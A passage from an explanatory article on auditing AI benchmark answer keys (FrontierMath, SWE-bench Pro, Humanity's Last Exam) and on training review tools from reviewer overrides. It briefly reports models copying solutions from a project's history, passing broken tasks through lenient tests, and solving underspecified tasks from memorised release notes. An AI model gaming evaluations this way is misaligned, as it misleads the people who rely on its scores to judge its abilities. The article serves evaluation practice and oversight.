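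The 2024 estimate came from a random sample, which is the right way to choose what to check, but it could include only the errors that the reviewers were able to detect. If the true rate was already 42%, the second reviewers found about one faulty problem in eight. That ratio is approximate because the benchmark grew after 2024 and Epoch may since have adopted a broader definition of an error. The 2% figure was even weaker evidence because it counted only errors that somebody had already noticed.

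Correcting the answer key raised the models' scores across the board but left their rankings similar, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The old version was therefore still nearly as useful for choosing between models, but anyone who had used it to judge how capable they were would have underestimated them.

The old errors also made some problems look too hard for models. In October 2025 Epoch found that models had together solved 57% of the Tier 1–3 problems at least once, and guessed that this share would stay below 70% even with more attempts. After allowing 10% for errors, it concluded that the models of the time probably could not solve about 20% of the problems. Errors turned out to affect 43% of the problems in those tiers, so some of that 20% probably had a wrong answer or an ambiguous question.

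A team with its own answer key can look for items where several models give the same answer but it differs from the key. FrontierMath's answers are mostly large numbers or complicated expressions, and Besiroglu and colleagues put the chance of guessing one at under 1%. Two models are therefore unlikely to reach the same wrong answer by luck, though they may share a mistake because they were trained on similar material. Such a match is a good reason to have someone solve the problem again without seeing either answer.

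### SWE-bench Pro: two reviews of the same flags

SWE-bench Pro tests whether AI models can change real software projects, and it uses hidden tests as the answer key. OpenAI recommended it in February 2026 and withdrew the recommendation in July, after the audit described in its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

An automated filter first examined the benchmark's 731 public tasks, along with models' attempts at them, and flagged 286 as possibly broken. OpenAI then had those 286 reviewed in two ways. In one, AI agents inspected the project's files and ran tests, several times per task, and a researcher read their summaries and decided. In the other, five experienced software engineers reviewed each task. They formed their own judgement from the task description, the tests and the reference solution before consulting the AI's analysis, and they escalated disagreements and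 cases they were unsure about.

| Review of the 286 flagged tasks | Agents and a researcher | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks judged broken | 200 | 249 |
| Share of the flagged tasks | 70% | 87% |
| Share of all 731 tasks | 27.4% | 34.1% |

OpenAI reports a 74% overlap between the two reviews in the categories of fault, such as tests that are too strict or descriptions that leave out a requirement. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes this as the two sides agreeing "in 74 percent of cases", which sounds like agreement on whether a task was broken. The published totals are not enough to calculate that agreement. One review judged 200 of the 286 flagged tasks broken and the other judged 249 broken, so at least 163 tasks must have been judged broken by both. Their verdicts could have matched on anywhere from 57% to 83% of the flagged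 tasks.

The higher figure may be more accurate. OpenAI adds that "not broken" was not the engineers' most common label for any flagged task. If "flagged" refers to the agents' 200 tasks, the engineers confirmed all of them and added 49 more.

OpenAI published the totals from both reviews and estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro was broken, without settling on a single verdict for each task. Such an estimate is enough for deciding whether to keep using a benchmark, but repairing one requires a decision on every task. OpenAI does not maintain SWE-bench Pro, so it could stop recommending the benchmark but could not correct it, whereas Epoch could issue a new version of its own answer key.

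#### Faults that produce no failure

The two reviews differed most over tests that check too little and so let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers gave this as the most common issue for 9.4% of the benchmark (about 69 tasks) and the agents for 4.1% (about 30). Such tests attract no attention because solutions pass, whereas a test that is too strict makes good solutions fail, which prompts someone to investigate. The Decoder describes an overly strict test in one task, where the instructions asked for a single space but the hidden test expected two.

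Models' scores suggest that passing results deserved more scrutiny. The best score on the public tasks had reached 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. If 200 tasks were broken, only 531 were sound, so a model with that score must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Lenient tests could explain some of these passes. The Decoder also reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from a project's history.

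Both reviews covered only the tasks that the filter had flagged, so the 30% leaves out any broken tasks among the other 445. If 5% of those were broken, that would add about 22 broken tasks. OpenAI does not describe mixing unflagged tasks into the engineers' work. Engineers who expect every task to be suspect may call too many of them broken. Including a few dozen unflagged tasks would have tested both for this bias and for broken tasks that the filter missed.

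### Humanity's Last Exam: a dispute over the error rate

Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of expert-level questions from many fields. In 2025 FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI for science, audited the benchmark's chemistry and biology questions using human experts and an AI agent that searches published papers. It estimated that published evidence directly contradicted the answers to about 29% of the text-only questions. After a follow-up expert review, the benchmark's makers reported a rate of about 18% for a subset covering biology, chemistry and health.

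One of the two rates counts conflicts with the literature, and the other counts experts who disagreed with the key. An expert may accept an answer that some papers contradict, and a paper can be wrong. For each disputed answer, a log should therefore record whether the conflict was with the literature or with an expert. The maintainer can then correct the answers that are plainly wrong and rewrite or remove the questions on which the field is divided.

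### Training the tool on overrides

A team could use a log of thousands of settled disputes to retrain the model, adjust the threshold or supply examples in the prompt. Any of these can make the tool worse if the team assumes the reviewer's overrides are correct.

#### An override may be wrong

In the invented example, a team that treated the reviewer's verdict as correct in every disagreement would give the tool wrong labels for 1,025 of the 2,950 disputed items, or 35%. These include the 170 faults that only the tool caught, so the tool would learn to ignore the cases where it is most useful.

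The team should take its labels from evidence rather than from whoever had the final say. A confirmed failing test makes a good label, and so does a later outage traced to the item. An arbiter also helps. The one in the earlier calculation would settle 191 of the disputes wrongly, making about 6% of the labels wrong instead of 35%. Unsettled disputes should stay out of the training data.

Later outcomes reveal only the mistakes in which the team released a faulty item. If a reviewer dismisses a real fault, a customer may eventually complain. But a sound item that the team blocks never reaches a customer, so someone has to re-examine a random sample of blocked items to find these mistakes.

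#### Disputed items are not typical

A tool trained only on the disputed items would learn the wrong patterns, even if every label were correct.

| Invented example | Faulty, if the tool flagged the item | Faulty, if the tool cleared the item |
|---|---|---|
| All 20,000 items | 31% | 0.9% |
| The 2,950 disputed items | 8.6% | 12.3% |

Across all items, a flag from the tool makes a fault far more likely. Among disputed items, however, a flag makes a fault slightly less likely, because the reviewer cleared every disputed item the tool flagged and is a little more reliable than the tool. Training the tool only on disputes could therefore teach it to treat its own warning signs as evidence that an item is sound. Adding checked items from the agreements corrects this, with each weighted by the number of similar items it represents, as when estimating the total number of faults.

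OpenAI's audit of an earlier benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, shows how much a selection of contested cases can leave out. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers examined 138 of its 500 tasks, all of which the model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any issue they raised. They found flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks, though three experts had approved each of those tasks in 2024.

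The 59.4% figure applies to tasks that were difficult for models and amounts to about 16% of the whole benchmark. The audit did not cover the 362 tasks that o3 solved reliably, where overly lenient tests would be most likely to go unnoticed.

Agreement with the key could be misleading too. A newer model, GPT-5.2, solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one, the hidden tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the description did not explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. A team that checked only disagreements between the model and the key would have recorded this as a correct answer.

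Ordinary review of items the tool did not flag also helps catch errors the tool misses. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this for SNAP, the US food assistance programme, by counting how many jurisdictions could reach a target. When the AI flagged 60% of the errors it could detect, 17 jurisdictions reached the target if staff reviewed only flagged cases, and 25 did if staff also reviewed some unflagged cases. When the AI flagged all the errors it could detect, the numbers were 21 and 27. Ordinary review helped even then because the AI cannot detect some kinds of error. The detection rates are assumptions, so the simulation supports the general point better than the exact counts.

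#### A tool that agrees too well

Reviewers like a tool that agrees with them, and a vendor that trains its tool on reviewers' overrides will tend to produce one. The next table shows what happens in the invented example if the tool learns to adopt the reviewer's verdict on half or all of the items on which the two used to disagree.

| Disputed items on which the tool now copies the reviewer | Agreement | Tool's accuracy | Faults that neither flags | Total cost if either can block |
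|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 90% | 30 | 3,355 |
| Half | 93% | 92% | 115 | about 4,150 |
| All | 100% | 94% | 200 | 4,950 |

The tool's accuracy and its agreement with the reviewer both improve at each step. But the number of faults that neither the tool nor the reviewer flags rises from 30 to 200, and by the last row the tool catches nothing that the reviewer misses. The cost of letting the tool decide alone rises only from 4,900 to 4,950, so a team that tested only the tool would not notice that the two together were missing more faults.

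Before each update, the team should therefore count how many of the reviewer's misses the tool catches. A set of 200 planted faults is enough to reveal a large change. The reviewer would miss about 40 of them, and the original tool would catch about 34 of those. A tool that had learned to copy the reviewer on half the disputed items would catch about 17. The team can set a minimum in advance and reject any update that falls below it, even if the new version is more accurate overall.

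#### A held-out set that people judge blind

The team also needs a set of ordinary items that it never uses for training or for choosing thresholds. People should label these items without seeing the tool's output, because seeing it makes them more likely to agree with the tool.

Scale AI, a company that produces training data, used this kind of check for GSM1k, a set of 1,000 school-level mathematics problems. Scale AI's *Math* describes how a separate group of people solved each problem without seeing the original answer. The company discarded every problem on which the two answers differed. It published only 50 problems so that developers could not train on the rest. Discarding is reasonable for a test of arithmetic, but a review team should send such items to an arbiter and keep them, because otherwise its held-out set would contain only easy cases.

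Scores on a small held-out set can mislead. Epoch AI withholds some FrontierMath solutions from OpenAI, which funded the benchmark and has access to most of the others. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares GPT-5.4 Pro's scores on the held-out problems with its scores on the rest, using the original version of the benchmark. The model scored lower on the held-out problems in Tiers 1–3 (42% against 52%) but much higher on them in Tier 4 (55% against 25%). Chance could explain both gaps. The held-out part of Tier 4 had only 20 problems, so a single answer moved the score by five points.

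Each time a team adjusts the tool after looking at its held-out results, it fits the tool a little more closely to those items. Li and colleagues avoided this by finalizing their rule before looking at any held-out results. A team that updates its tool every month can't keep reusing one held-out set without its results influencing later updates, so it has to keep adding newly labelled items and retiring old ones. The retired items can go into the training data, since their labels are more reliable than most overrides.
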